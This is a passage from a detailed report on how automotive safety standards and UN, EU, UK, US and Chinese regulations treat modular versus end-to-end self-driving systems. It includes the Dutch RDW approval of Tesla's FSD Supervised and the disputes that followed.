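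The same steps apply to the pedestrian requirement. Suppose the developer accepts one collision with a crossing pedestrian per 100 million kilometres of night driving, and the car meets such a pedestrian every 10 kilometres. That allows one collision per ten million encounters. If the car has ten frames in which to detect the pedestrian in time to stop, and has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing her in each, the probability that it misses her in all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, so the target of 95 per cent looks more than sufficient.

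But frames are not independent. If one pedestrian in 10,000 wears clothes so dark that the detector misses her in every frame, the average detection rate barely changes, yet the car fails 1,000 times as often as the developer allowed. A better requirement would limit how often the detector misses the same person throughout a series of frames. A rule that Hawkins lists helps by requiring developers to show why the detailed requirements are enough to achieve the safety requirements they came from, or to prevent or mitigate the AI system's insufficiencies. Developers must also report any conditions in which the AI system doesn't meet its requirements, so that engineers can protect the vehicle in some other way.

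In a modular stack, developers can write this requirement for the detector and specify a dataset with enough pedestrians for each combination of clothing, distance and light. In an end-to-end system, the AI element is the entire stack and its output is a trajectory, so the requirement becomes that the trajectory stops short of the pedestrian. A frame-by-frame target makes little sense there. The training data has to demonstrate safe driving as well as include the right scenes. If the human drivers in the recordings braked late for people in dark clothes, the network may learn to do the same, and just counting the pedestrians in the dataset won't reveal it.

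Two of the document's annexes are relevant to the problem of missing units. One covers how to identify software units within systems based on neural networks, and the other analyzes gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. Both are informative, meaning they give guidance that developers need not follow to conform. An ISO draft from August 2024 also lists saliency maps and interpretable latent features among the possible measures. Neither annex removes the difficulty that Salay and colleagues described, because dividing a network into units lets developers reuse old test results only if the units keep their functions after retraining. According to ISO's published scope statement, the document does not go into detail on specific methods such as deep neural networks.

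### UL 4600: a safety case for any design

UL 4600, which the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman, who warned about carrying old safety data over to a redesigned Waymo car, led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists many topics that the safety case should address, such as particular hazards and kinds of fault. Developers may omit some topics if they explain why, but may omit others only if those topics are inherently incompatible with their product. The standard does not prescribe an architecture, test mileage or acceptable level of risk.

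A developer with a modular stack might divide the claim about pedestrians at night into claims about detection, prediction, planning and braking, then argue that the list omits nothing relevant to safety. A developer with a single network could divide the same claim by situation, into claims about lit streets, unlit streets, rain and glare. This developer would support each claim with track tests and simulations, and would also need to claim that the simulator is accurate enough. UL 4600 allows both arguments, but the second needs structure in the description of the operational design domain instead of in the software.

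The developer also has to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is false. These are easier to define for a modular stack. Suppose the developer claims that the detector misses fewer than one in 10,000 pedestrians at 40 metres. Engineers can find the misses in the logs by checking later frames, in which the pedestrian was closer and easier to recognise. If they found ten misses in 20,000 encounters, when fewer than two would be expected, that would be strong evidence against the claim, even if nobody had been hurt.

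With a single network, the indicator could be how late the car starts to brake or how close it comes to the pedestrian. Engineers can measure both, but they may not find out which part of the argument was wrong. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a proposal to base the initial estimate of risk on a strong safety case, then update the estimate with data from the road. In the "black box" version, developers monitor only system-level events. In the "white box" version, they also monitor component failures and violated assumptions, which can refute individual claims, so they have more chances to discover a mistake before someone dies.

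### Hazard analysis for a single network

All four standards require some analysis of how the system could fail. Pitale and colleagues, who divide a network into rated blocks (see the discussion of error propagation), start from the guidewords of conventional analysis, such as "incorrect value" and "missing value". They link each guideword to a typical AI failure, and that failure to its effect on the road. An engineer working on the pedestrian requirement could start from "missing value", identify which blocks might miss a person in the dark, and look for a safeguard against each failure.

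They applied the method to a reference design assembled from published generative driving models, then added safeguards. A policy monitor checks whether the scene is unfamiliar or the network uncertain. A safety evaluator rejects trajectories that break rules or the laws of physics, and an arbitrator chooses the most confident plan that passes both checks. Some of the risk scores, which multiply severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, fell as follows:

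| Failure | Safeguard | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mispredicted motion of others in bad weather | Checks that plans are consistent over time | 252 | 63 |
| Phantom objects caused by low-precision computing | Monitor calibrated for low precision | 252 | 63 |
| Training data without new kinds of road user | Continual collection of new examples | 216 | 54 |
| Physically impossible manoeuvres | Check against vehicle dynamics | 150 | 50 |
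| Wrong labels or sensor calibration in the data | Data cleaning | 80 | 40 |

The improvements are expert judgements, like the original scores. In every row, the experts lowered the detection rating to 1, the best possible, and left the other two ratings unchanged. This is odd for the training data, because collecting new examples should make the failure less common, not easier to detect. The fault tree also shows which failures can no longer cause harm on their own if the safeguard works. An assessor would still need test results to accept that the safeguard works.

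### Meeting level D with a checker

Defenders of end-to-end driving can argue that the network doesn't have to reach level D. ISO 26262 allows developers to split a requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, each of which could satisfy it alone. If QM counts as 0 and levels A to D as 1 to 4, the two elements' levels must add up to the original requirement's level. A level D requirement can therefore be split into C and A, B and B, or D and QM.

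In the last of these splits, the developer builds the end-to-end planner under ordinary quality management and an onboard checker to level D. The checker must be able to prevent the collision with the pedestrian whatever the planner proposes. It can use lidar, which works in the dark, and conventional software with clear units and full specifications. Salay and colleagues' objections to a network without units then no longer matter for this requirement. BMW makes a similar claim for its traffic-jam system, in which the comfort channel is not safety-critical.

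This argument is good and probably offers the most practical way to fit an end-to-end planner into ISO 26262. But level D describes protection against faults, and the standard explicitly excludes nominal performance. A lidar that meets its specification may still detect a person in black clothes too late. Developers need ISO 21448 for that, along with evidence that the planner and the checker don't miss the same pedestrians. The checker also has to handle someone standing at the kerb. If it treats her as someone who may step out, the car will often brake unnecessarily, and if it uses a learned predictor, part of the level D requirement applies to a neural network again.

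The experts at the seminar thought the most promising architectures were safety envelopes, which limit what a learned component may do, and diverse components. They warned developers not to claim diversity without proof that the components are dissimilar. They also pointed out that conventional safeguards take away much of the benefit of a learned system's ability to generalise. They still saw resolving disagreements between a monitor and the learned component as an open problem.

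### What the texts require and what assessors expect

ISO 26262's tables mark techniques as recommended or highly recommended, and developers can use others if they explain why these meet the underlying requirement. In practice, people often read "highly recommended" as an obligation. Even Salay and colleagues write that a level D item would "require" independent parallel redundancy, which the relevant table marks as highly recommended. They proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique instead of the technique itself. A rule about variable names, for example, would become a requirement to use accepted methods of making the implementation clear.

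The freedom to give reasons helps developers only if assessors accept those reasons. For a conventional component, an assessor can compare the development process with decades of practice. For learned components, according to Troubitsyna and colleagues, engineers can offer only test results, because there is no established framework for arguing from how the components were developed. A developer with a single network can comply with the text of the standards in principle and still have trouble convincing an assessor who expects a list of units, each with its own tests. The developer of a modular stack has such a list, but the seminar's participants warned against treating compliance as ticking off requirements.

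One route in ISO 26262 needs no knowledge of the internal structure. Under its "proven in use" argument, developers can rely on the record of a component already on the road. For level D, the rate of incidents that could violate a safety goal must be below one in a billion hours, at a confidence of 70 per cent. With no incidents at all, the same formula as for test mileage gives

n = −ln(1 − 0.7) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.2 billion hours

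At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours, which is less than one per cent of that figure. Incidents count even if they cause no crash, and developers have to show that any change to the component leaves the old record valid. In practice, they cannot use this route for a network that they retrain every few weeks.

### The next editions

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), the software part of the second edition, was reviewed in 2024 and remains current. A third edition is well advanced. Its draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes such as verification, change management and proven-in-use arguments, has a 12-week ballot from 14 October 2026 and still excludes nominal performance.

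UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would be published in 2027. A Chinese version of the post expected the edition to keep the existing software requirements, adapt them further to machine learning, add guidance on training data, and agree with ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/PAS 8800. These predictions date from the start of work on the edition, so they are weak evidence of what the final text will contain about end-to-end systems.

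ISO/PAS 8800 will change too, since ISO has marked it for revision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group on AI in vehicles heard a presentation on the specification in June 2026 and aims to submit its own formal document in June 2027.

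## How do the rules for driverless vehicles treat each architecture?

Companies can usually choose whether to follow an ISO standard, but they have to obey vehicle regulations. A regulation could set separate requirements for end-to-end systems, or require documents that are harder to produce for one design than for another. If it set requirements only for how the vehicle drives, the architecture would make no formal difference.

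### The two UN regulations

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for countries where an authority grants type approval, meaning it decides before sale that a vehicle type or system meets the regulations. R185 covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a separate agreement whose members include the United States. GTR 26 took roughly ten years to finalise, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

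Neither text took effect at once. The United Nations (2026) still calls R185 a draft in its 30 July notice to member governments. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than one-fifth of the member countries object within six months. GTR 26 has no direct legal force in any country. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should start the process of bringing all or part of it into national law, and must give the forum its reasons in writing if it decides it can't.

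The January 2026 draft of GTR 26 required an automated driving system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", to obey local traffic rules, and not to cause collisions by its driving. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry in the United States, supported the regulation but objected that nobody has defined the careful driver in measurable terms and that some collisions are unavoidable even when the system works properly. These objections apply equally to every architecture.

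Because the safety requirement includes no numerical threshold, an authority depends heavily on the manufacturer's evidence. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and reporting from the road, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs is a website that indexes and summarises vehicle regulation documents.

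A safety management system is the set of processes by which a manufacturer finds, reduces and tracks risks, from development until the vehicles are retired. An auditor might ask who reviews a near miss with a cyclist, how quickly the review leads to a change, and who can stop a release. A company with a single end-to-end network can answer these questions as well as one with a modular stack. But it needs a stricter process for updates, because retraining the network after the near miss may also change how the car behaves in unrelated situations.

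The manufacturer must also present a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task safely. As under UL 4600, a modular developer can divide the safety case by component, while the developer of a single network can divide it by driving situation.

**Testing.** The manufacturer must combine virtual, track and real-road tests, and the authority can run its own tests to confirm the results. The draft also requires evidence that the simulations are credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers this requirement too prescriptive because it extends to the qualifications of the staff who run the simulation tools.

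Although the regulation doesn't mention architecture, the same requirement is likely to be harder to meet for a single network. Developers of a modular stack can test the planner in a simulator that produces only lists of objects, and test the detector separately on real images. A single network needs simulated sensor data realistic enough to make it drive as it would on the road, so its developer has to prove that a much more complicated simulator is credible.

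After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report serious incidents. In the draft, these included any injury that needed medical attention and any case in which a vehicle had to be towed away. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that a visit to a pharmacy for a bandage might count.

Authorities may also want to know about near misses. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators, based on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The best indicator, the distance to the vehicle ahead, had an area under the curve of 0.883, which means it has an 88 per cent chance of rating a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. An indicator based on the time left before a collision scored 0.832.

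Such indicators work for any architecture, but a single network without auxiliary outputs needs separate perception software to measure the distances. Under any architecture, a car that never detects a cyclist may not record a near miss with her.

### AI and internal design in the UN rules

The drafters intended GTR 26 to be "performance based and technology neutral", according to the January draft. CLEPA, which represents European car suppliers, calls the result strictly technology-neutral in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). These suppliers sell parts for all kinds of driving stack and helped to write the rules. Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), written for the law firm Shoosmiths, describes them similarly. By contrast, UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, sets prescriptive limits that an end-to-end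 system may be unable to guarantee.

The draft of GTR 26 also included a statement on the use of artificial intelligence. CLEPA and OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, submitted *ADS: Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence* in December 2025. Japan has since asked the drafting group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, so the statement does not seem to have settled how to assess these systems.

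A guidance document accompanies the two regulations and sets their text beside explanations and examples. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that the guidance introduces no new obligations. It also covers how manufacturers should describe their systems, which is where architecture is most likely to affect an approval. The developer of a modular stack can give the authority a diagram with a defined output between each pair of modules. An equally accurate diagram of PilotNet would show a camera, one network and a steering command. The authority has no rule against this, but it will probably want more evidence about what happens inside the network.

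Manufacturers also have to explain how they compare their system with a competent and careful driver. A proposed amendment to the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let them use a model of such a driver, assess the vehicle's behaviour in some other way, or combine the two. No approach would count as better than the others.

A very simple driver model can assume that the driver takes one second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 30 km/h, this driver needs about 13.3 metres to stop and would avoid a cyclist who appears 15 metres ahead, so the automated car would have to avoid the cyclist too. An authority can check this on a track without looking inside the software. But the requirement depends on the assumed reaction time. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the model driver would hit the cyclist, and a car that did the same might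 still pass.

The UK told the drafting group in September 2026 that some requirements in R185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. These gaps leave room for judgement, so one authority might accept a safety case for a single network that another would reject. Countries that apply R185 recognise each other's approvals, so a developer could apply to the authority it expects to be most receptive. The forum has set up a workshop, which first met on 15 October, where authorities and manufacturers can compare interpretations. This should reduce the differences.

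The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency have also raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with some other vehicle parts. A supplier such as Wayve or Mobileye could then avoid repeating the full assessment for every carmaker that buys its system. The UK warned that it may be hard to divide the requirements and legal responsibility between supplier and carmaker, and that one might withhold information from the other. The approval would cover the whole driving system, so developers of modular stacks could not use this route to get a detector or planner approved separately.

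### Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems

On 2 October 2026, Japan submitted a paper on end-to-end systems to the drafting group. The paper defines them as systems in which a single AI model performs the entire driving task, from perception to decision-making. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan credits them with flexible responses to traffic and lower costs, because they depend less on detailed maps. But Japan is concerned that people have limited insight into such a system's decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident.

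Japan proposes to deal with these concerns in three steps:

1. The group identifies the key issues with end-to-end driving.
2. It discusses and organises them, and considers whether end-to-end systems need specific requirements.
3. It considers amendments to the regulations on the basis of its conclusions.

This is a plan for a discussion, and Japan has not proposed a specific requirement. The definition will need work first, because it is unclear whether it covers hybrids such as UniAD and Waymo's system, though it clearly covers PilotNet for steering. If the group wrote a stricter rule for a "single AI model", a developer might avoid it by dividing the network in two, without making the system any safer.

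Japan's concern about visibility is well founded, but it also applies to the learned detectors in a modular stack. Requiring the system to "explain its decisions" would do little to address this concern, since a written explanation may have had no effect on the trajectory. The authority would learn more by asking the developer to show that removing a cyclist from the sensor data changes the trajectory.

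Track test results can be hard to reproduce because the input is never exactly the same. The sun moves, and the dummy cyclist arrives a few centimetres further to the left. A finished network will normally give the same output only if the input is identical and the computer performs the calculations in the same way. The research autopilots in the CCTest study sometimes failed a test after passing a harder one, so a pass in one run may be weak evidence that the system will pass the next.

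Authorities could respond by repeating their tests. A car that hits the cyclist in one run out of ten has a 90 per cent chance of passing a single test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails less than a tenth of the time, which is still a modest claim, testers would need 29 independent passes in a row. The calculation is the same for a modular stack, but its developer can also give the planner exactly the same object list repeatedly, which makes a fault in the planner easier to reproduce.

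A specific requirement would be most useful for accident investigation. A single network may leave no readable record like Uber's logs from the Tempe crash, so investigators would have to replay the scene. A rule requiring manufacturers to keep the software version and the sensor data from the last seconds before a crash would help with every architecture, and the drafting group could write it without defining "end-to-end".

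The group has listed end-to-end systems on the agenda for its meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The five-day agenda also includes many other subjects, such as user safety, in-service reporting and the assessment of the competent and careful driver. The group's mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments to the regulations, and its work plan runs until 2028. Developers that apply for approval soon after R185 takes effect will therefore probably not face requirements written specifically for end-to-end systems.

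### The UN working group on AI

A separate UN group deals with AI in all vehicle safety systems. The UK and Germany proposed the group in March 2025 because manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, and approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies developed the AI (GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025)). A year later, Sweden's representative told the World Forum that authorities still needed clarity on how to assess the use of AI.

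Countries and industry groups had already disagreed about whether AI needed its own rules. In an early debate recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, Russia's expert argued that AI is software and therefore a design feature, for which regulators should not write design requirements. He also said it was impossible to verify the performance of AI systems, and suggested that an audit could cover ways to reduce the risk. In 2022, France's expert called transparency the basis for trust in AI and stressed that people must be able to check that AI systems work properly (GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022)).

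The working group's draft reference document treats end-to-end systems as a separate use of AI, alongside perception, planning and motion control. It lists risks at each stage of development and use, such as a badly defined purpose, poisoned training data, too few tests, and changes in road conditions after training. "Black-box behaviour" is among the risks that come from the model and its training. Almost all the other risks can also occur in a modular stack that uses learned components.

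The members don't agree on how far the document should go. In May 2026, Germany and Japan proposed adding recommended requirements for risk classification, datasets, test thresholds and evaluation of the system throughout the vehicle's life. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, wanted neutral statements of fact that would not pre-empt later decisions about regulation. The United States marked parts of the draft as outside the group's mandate and reserved its position on others, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The document may become a useful checklist for auditors, but it will not bind manufacturers unless the World Forum turns parts of it into a regulation.

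### The Dutch proposal for an AI management system

On 22 October 2026, the Netherlands suggested to the working group that authorities should regulate AI mainly through the manufacturer's organisational processes. Companies would run an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover data, model development, verification and validation, change control, and on-road monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the Netherlands wants to avoid both special AI tests for each product and a new approval for each model update.

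This would suit end-to-end developers, who retrain often, and it would let any company correct dangerous behaviour quickly. A long approval process would have delayed Waymo's fix for its school-bus fault, for example.

But an earlier Waymo update had caused that fault, and the company's own review did not catch it. Auditors can confirm that a company has a process for checking retrained networks without finding out whether the latest one still stops for school buses. In 2022, OICA's expert had accepted that new versions of AI software need their own approval if they are relevant to type approval. As a compromise, companies could release updates without waiting for approval if they sent the authority each update's results on a fixed set of tests. The set would have to include tests that earlier versions passed, and the authority would need to keep some scenes secret so that developers could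 not train on them.

### Rules in the EU, the UK, the United States and China

The main laws in the EU, the UK and the United States do not set separate requirements for modular and end-to-end systems. These laws differ more in who decides whether a vehicle is safe enough and in how much the manufacturer must reveal about its design.

| Rules | Who decides before the vehicle goes into use | Effect of architecture |
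|---|---|---|
| UN R185 | Approval authority | Through documentation |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval authority | Through documentation |
| EU AI Act | No separate decision for vehicles | None directly |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Secretary of State | None in the legal test |
| US federal law | Manufacturer | None before sale |
| China's national rules | National authorities | Unclear |

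The EU had its own rules for driverless vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, four years before R185. Burges Salmon's *EU type approval for automated driving systems* explains that they originally applied only to vehicles produced in small series. The regulation combines performance requirements with an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept. In the recitals, the European Commission explains that tests alone are not enough because these systems are so complex, so manufacturers must also supply documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation also has criteria for safety management, virtual test results and data from vehicles in use, so it already contained most of the elements of the UN rules.

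The documentation includes an information form describing the driving system. In a draft of this form, the European Commission (2021) asked for the main driving functions under the heading "functional architecture" and gave object detection and planning as examples of basic performance. The developer of a modular system can fill in such a form almost directly from its design documents. The developer of a single network can truthfully answer that the network performs both functions, but cannot point to a separate part for each. That answer might be enough to complete the form, but the assessor might still have more questions.

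Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI don't apply directly to vehicles, which have their own safety legislation. But the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and robustness. Both a learned detector in a modular stack and a single end-to-end driving network can be safety components, so the Act does not favour either design. If the Commission later turned the transparency requirement into a demand for interpretable outputs, an end-to-end network would have more difficulty complying. The human oversight requirement would be hard to apply to any driverless car, because these cars are meant to operate without anyone watching them.

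**The UK.** Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State can authorise a vehicle that can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling it or monitoring the road. The government must set out safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is almost the same wording as in the UN rules. This test concerns only what the vehicle can do, but architecture may still matter in the evidence a company submits and after an accident. The Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles, and they will face the problem that Japan describes if the only record of a decision is the activity of a large network.

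Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves the driving system before sale. Federal safety standards have to be objective and measurable. NHTSA has examined how 81 of them apply to automated vehicles and other new designs (NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*). A vehicle can meet the standards for brakes, lights and crash protection with any kind of driving software.

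The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that the UN requirements for safety management and safety cases don't fit this approach, because they regulate a company's internal processes instead of the performance of its vehicles. It suggests that NHTSA could put these requirements in separate rules on procedures and reporting. If NHTSA did so, US developers would have to document their systems in much the same way as developers in Europe. Companies that sell in both markets will have to prepare most of these documents anyway.

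NHTSA's approach has moved away from the modular model. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the agency asked for comments on a framework organised around sensing, perception, planning and control, the parts of a conventional stack. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket for new voluntary guidance to replace its 2017 guidance. The proposed chapters include the safety case, behavioural competencies, verification and validation with advanced testing methods, and practical subjects such as work zones and emergency responders. A single network can have a behavioural competency, such as giving way to a cyclist, without a separate perception module. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* says the agency will release the drafts chapter by chapter.

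In the United States, architecture currently matters mainly after something has gone wrong. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which uses the reports to look for defects and can investigate or seek a recall. When Waymo recalled its software over the school buses, it could name the new prediction method as the cause. The maker of a single-network system might only be able to report that a retrained version passed stopped school buses and that a later version does not. NHTSA could still judge whether the dangerous behaviour had stopped, but it would have less reason to believe that the developer had removed the cause.

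**China.** China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the draft of GTR 26 and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The effect on end-to-end systems depends on what those provisions cover. Additional driving tests would apply equally to every architecture, though they might be harder to pass for a system that behaves inconsistently. Detailed requirements for perception or planning as separate functions would favour modular and hybrid stacks, and a company with a single network might have to add auxiliary outputs to sell its cars in China.

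## How did Tesla's supervised system win approval in the Netherlands?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) shows how an authority can apply detailed rules to a system its maker calls end-to-end. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it for use in the Netherlands, the first European country to allow it, according to CBS News' *Tesla owners approved to use self-driving features in Netherlands*. RDW approved it only as driver assistance. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be ready to take over at once, and they remain responsible for the driving.

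### The legal route

UN Regulation No. 171 (R171) covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. Živě.cz's *Autonomní Tesly budou příští rok jezdit i v Evropě* (2024) describes its main requirements. The system must monitor the driver and give increasingly insistent warnings if the driver stops paying attention, and the manufacturer must report to the authority once a year.

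Tesla's system doesn't comply with all of R171, so RDW also used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, Regulation 2018/858. Under this article, an authority can approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the manufacturer shows that the technology is at least as safe and clean as those rules require. The approval is provisional and applies only in the country that grants it, unless other member states recognise it. Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, its hands-free motorway system.

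According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, Tesla's system departs from the ordinary rules because it allows hands-free driving on roads other than motorways and can adapt the car's speed to other traffic when the speed limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate. Tesla also needed individual exemptions because current law does not fully fit "an end-to-end system that operates as a single entity" rather than as separate functions.

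The architecture therefore had a formal effect on this approval, which it does not have under the UN's technology-neutral rules for driverless vehicles. Tesla needed and received exemptions that a company with separate functions might have avoided. Traficom doesn't list the requirements Tesla was exempted from, so outsiders can't tell whether the network couldn't meet them or they made no sense for a single network.

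### What RDW tested

In June 2026, after questions in the Dutch parliament, the approval authority RDW described its work in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The assessment took more than 18 months. RDW spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather, and did more than 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. Some press reports mention 4,500 track scenarios and 400 requirements, but RDW gives neither figure in its explanation.

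Most of the 1.8 million kilometres probably came from Tesla's own test fleet, because a single car would have to average 600 km/h to cover that distance in 3,000 hours. RDW compared data from these test vehicles with data from recent Teslas without the system. It checked that Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

Comparing Teslas with other Teslas makes sense because the cars have similar brakes and crash protection. But RDW does not say who drove the test vehicles. In Finland, Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials, and they may be more attentive than ordinary customers. If Tesla's drivers also carried out the trials elsewhere, part of any difference in safety may have come from the drivers.

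The distance is also too short for a useful comparison of serious crashes. At the human crash rates in Waymo's US comparison, drivers would have about four injury crashes in 1.8 million kilometres, and only about 0.2 crashes with a serious injury or death. Dutch rates will differ, but not by enough to make the comparison useful. RDW must have relied mainly on more frequent events, such as hard braking or driver interventions, or on its own tests. It hasn't published the measures it used or the results.

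RDW's safety claim became slightly weaker between April and June. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it said "at least as safe", which is closer to what Article 39 requires. Both times it attributed the system's safety to strict driver monitoring, so neither claim is about how well the network drives on its own.

### Did RDW examine the network itself?

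In its public statements, RDW describes tests of the car's behaviour, checks on Tesla's data, and driver monitoring, but doesn't mention examining the network's activations or auxiliary outputs. An assessment under Article 39 can also include an audit of the manufacturer's organisation, a review of its safety concept and checks on its simulation tools, so RDW's engineers may know much more about the design than the public does. RDW says commercial confidentiality prevents it from giving details in every case.

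In slides for a Dutch conference on autonomous driving, Vroegop of RDW wrote that a vehicle's behaviour must be recognisable, predictable and explainable. A manufacturer could try to meet this standard by describing what the car does in each situation, without showing how the network reaches its decisions. RDW has not said what kind of explanation it accepted from Tesla.

The public evidence therefore shows that an authority can approve an end-to-end driver assistance system based mainly on its behaviour and the maker's processes. It doesn't show that RDW found a way to verify the network's internal computation.

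### The dispute over Tesla's data

On 15 June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given regulators in the Netherlands and Sweden its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing. Vincent Karremans, the Dutch transport minister, told parliament the next day that RDW had not relied on those figures, according to EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD* (2026). He said RDW had based the approval on its own independently verified tests. He refused to pause the approval but said he would consider sharing RDW's research with parliament (Dutch News' *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*).

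RDW's explanation is consistent with the minister's answer if the published statistics and the data from European test vehicles were separate datasets. RDW used data from Tesla but says it checked how Tesla collected them, which is a reasonable answer to the charge that it simply believed the manufacturer. Outsiders still can't check the comparison, because RDW has released neither the data nor the analysis.

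RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but it doesn't define "relevant". At the US rates used above, human drivers would have had more than 50 injury crashes over that distance. The record is impressive for cars and drivers together if RDW counts every injury crash, whoever caused it, but it is much weaker evidence of safety if RDW counts only crashes that the software caused.

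### The case against the approval

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, wrote to RDW six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked for evidence that the system improves safety beyond what automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping systems, which EU law already requires, achieve. It cited research by IIHS and a sister institute that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. It also asked how hands-free driving affects reaction times, and whether the monitoring system can detect a driver holding a phone.

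In June, ETSC urged ministers not to recognise the approval until someone other than Tesla had answered such questions in public. In its letter, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), ETSC argued that drivers pay less attention as a system appears more capable. The NTSB had linked this kind of overreliance to two fatal crashes in the United States. ETSC also objected that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate crashes involving these systems.

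US regulators are also investigating Tesla's software. According to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026), one NHTSA investigation concerns nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal, and another began after more than 50 reports of traffic violations. RDW replies that European cars run different software, so the two versions are not comparable. That is a fair reason not to apply the US findings directly to Europe, but it also means Tesla can't use its much larger US mileage as evidence that the European version is safe.

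According to Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*, Jukka Juhola of the Finnish agency Traficom asked colleagues in an email whether Tesla was really proposing hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Other officials asked how the system would handle elk, but a Danish official was impressed by how it drove through Copenhagen's rush hour.

Traficom later explained why ice matters even with an attentive driver. To correct the system's sudden mistake, the driver must first put their hands on a steering wheel that may already be turning. At 80 km/h, the car travels 11 metres for every half second this takes, and on ice the driver has little chance of recovering from a late correction. Traficom was also concerned about overtaking on winding two-way roads, where the cameras may not see far enough ahead. It was still positive overall and said the system often makes safer decisions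 than a human driver. Finland recognised the approval in November.

### Speeding

Tesla originally let drivers set the car to exceed the detected speed limit by a margin of up to 50 per cent. In a letter quoted by Claims Journal (2026), the Swedish Transport Administration warned that letting automated systems systematically exceed speed limits could undermine the law. According to Traficom, Tesla argued that without this margin the car might drive too slowly after detecting the wrong limit, or disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding.

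A road test in July supported the critics. The Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tried the system in 30 km/h zones in Brussels. SicurAUTO.it reports that the car broke the limit on 16 of 29 stretches, with an average speed of 44 km/h. It often displayed the wrong limit, and it tried to overtake cyclists in streets where cyclists have priority. The test was small and run by a campaigning group, but anyone with access to the car can repeat it.

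Germany's transport minister announced in October that Tesla had agreed to limit the margin to 10 per cent. RDW approved the change on 3 November, along with a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. The margin now resets to zero each time the driver starts the car. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that RDW considered these changes minor and found no unwanted effect on how the car drives.

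In a 30 km/h zone, the new margin lowers the highest setting from 45 to 33 km/h. Suppose a cyclist comes out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, and the car responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². From 33 km/h the car stops after 10.6 metres, but from 45 km/h it is still moving at about 21 km/h when it hits her.

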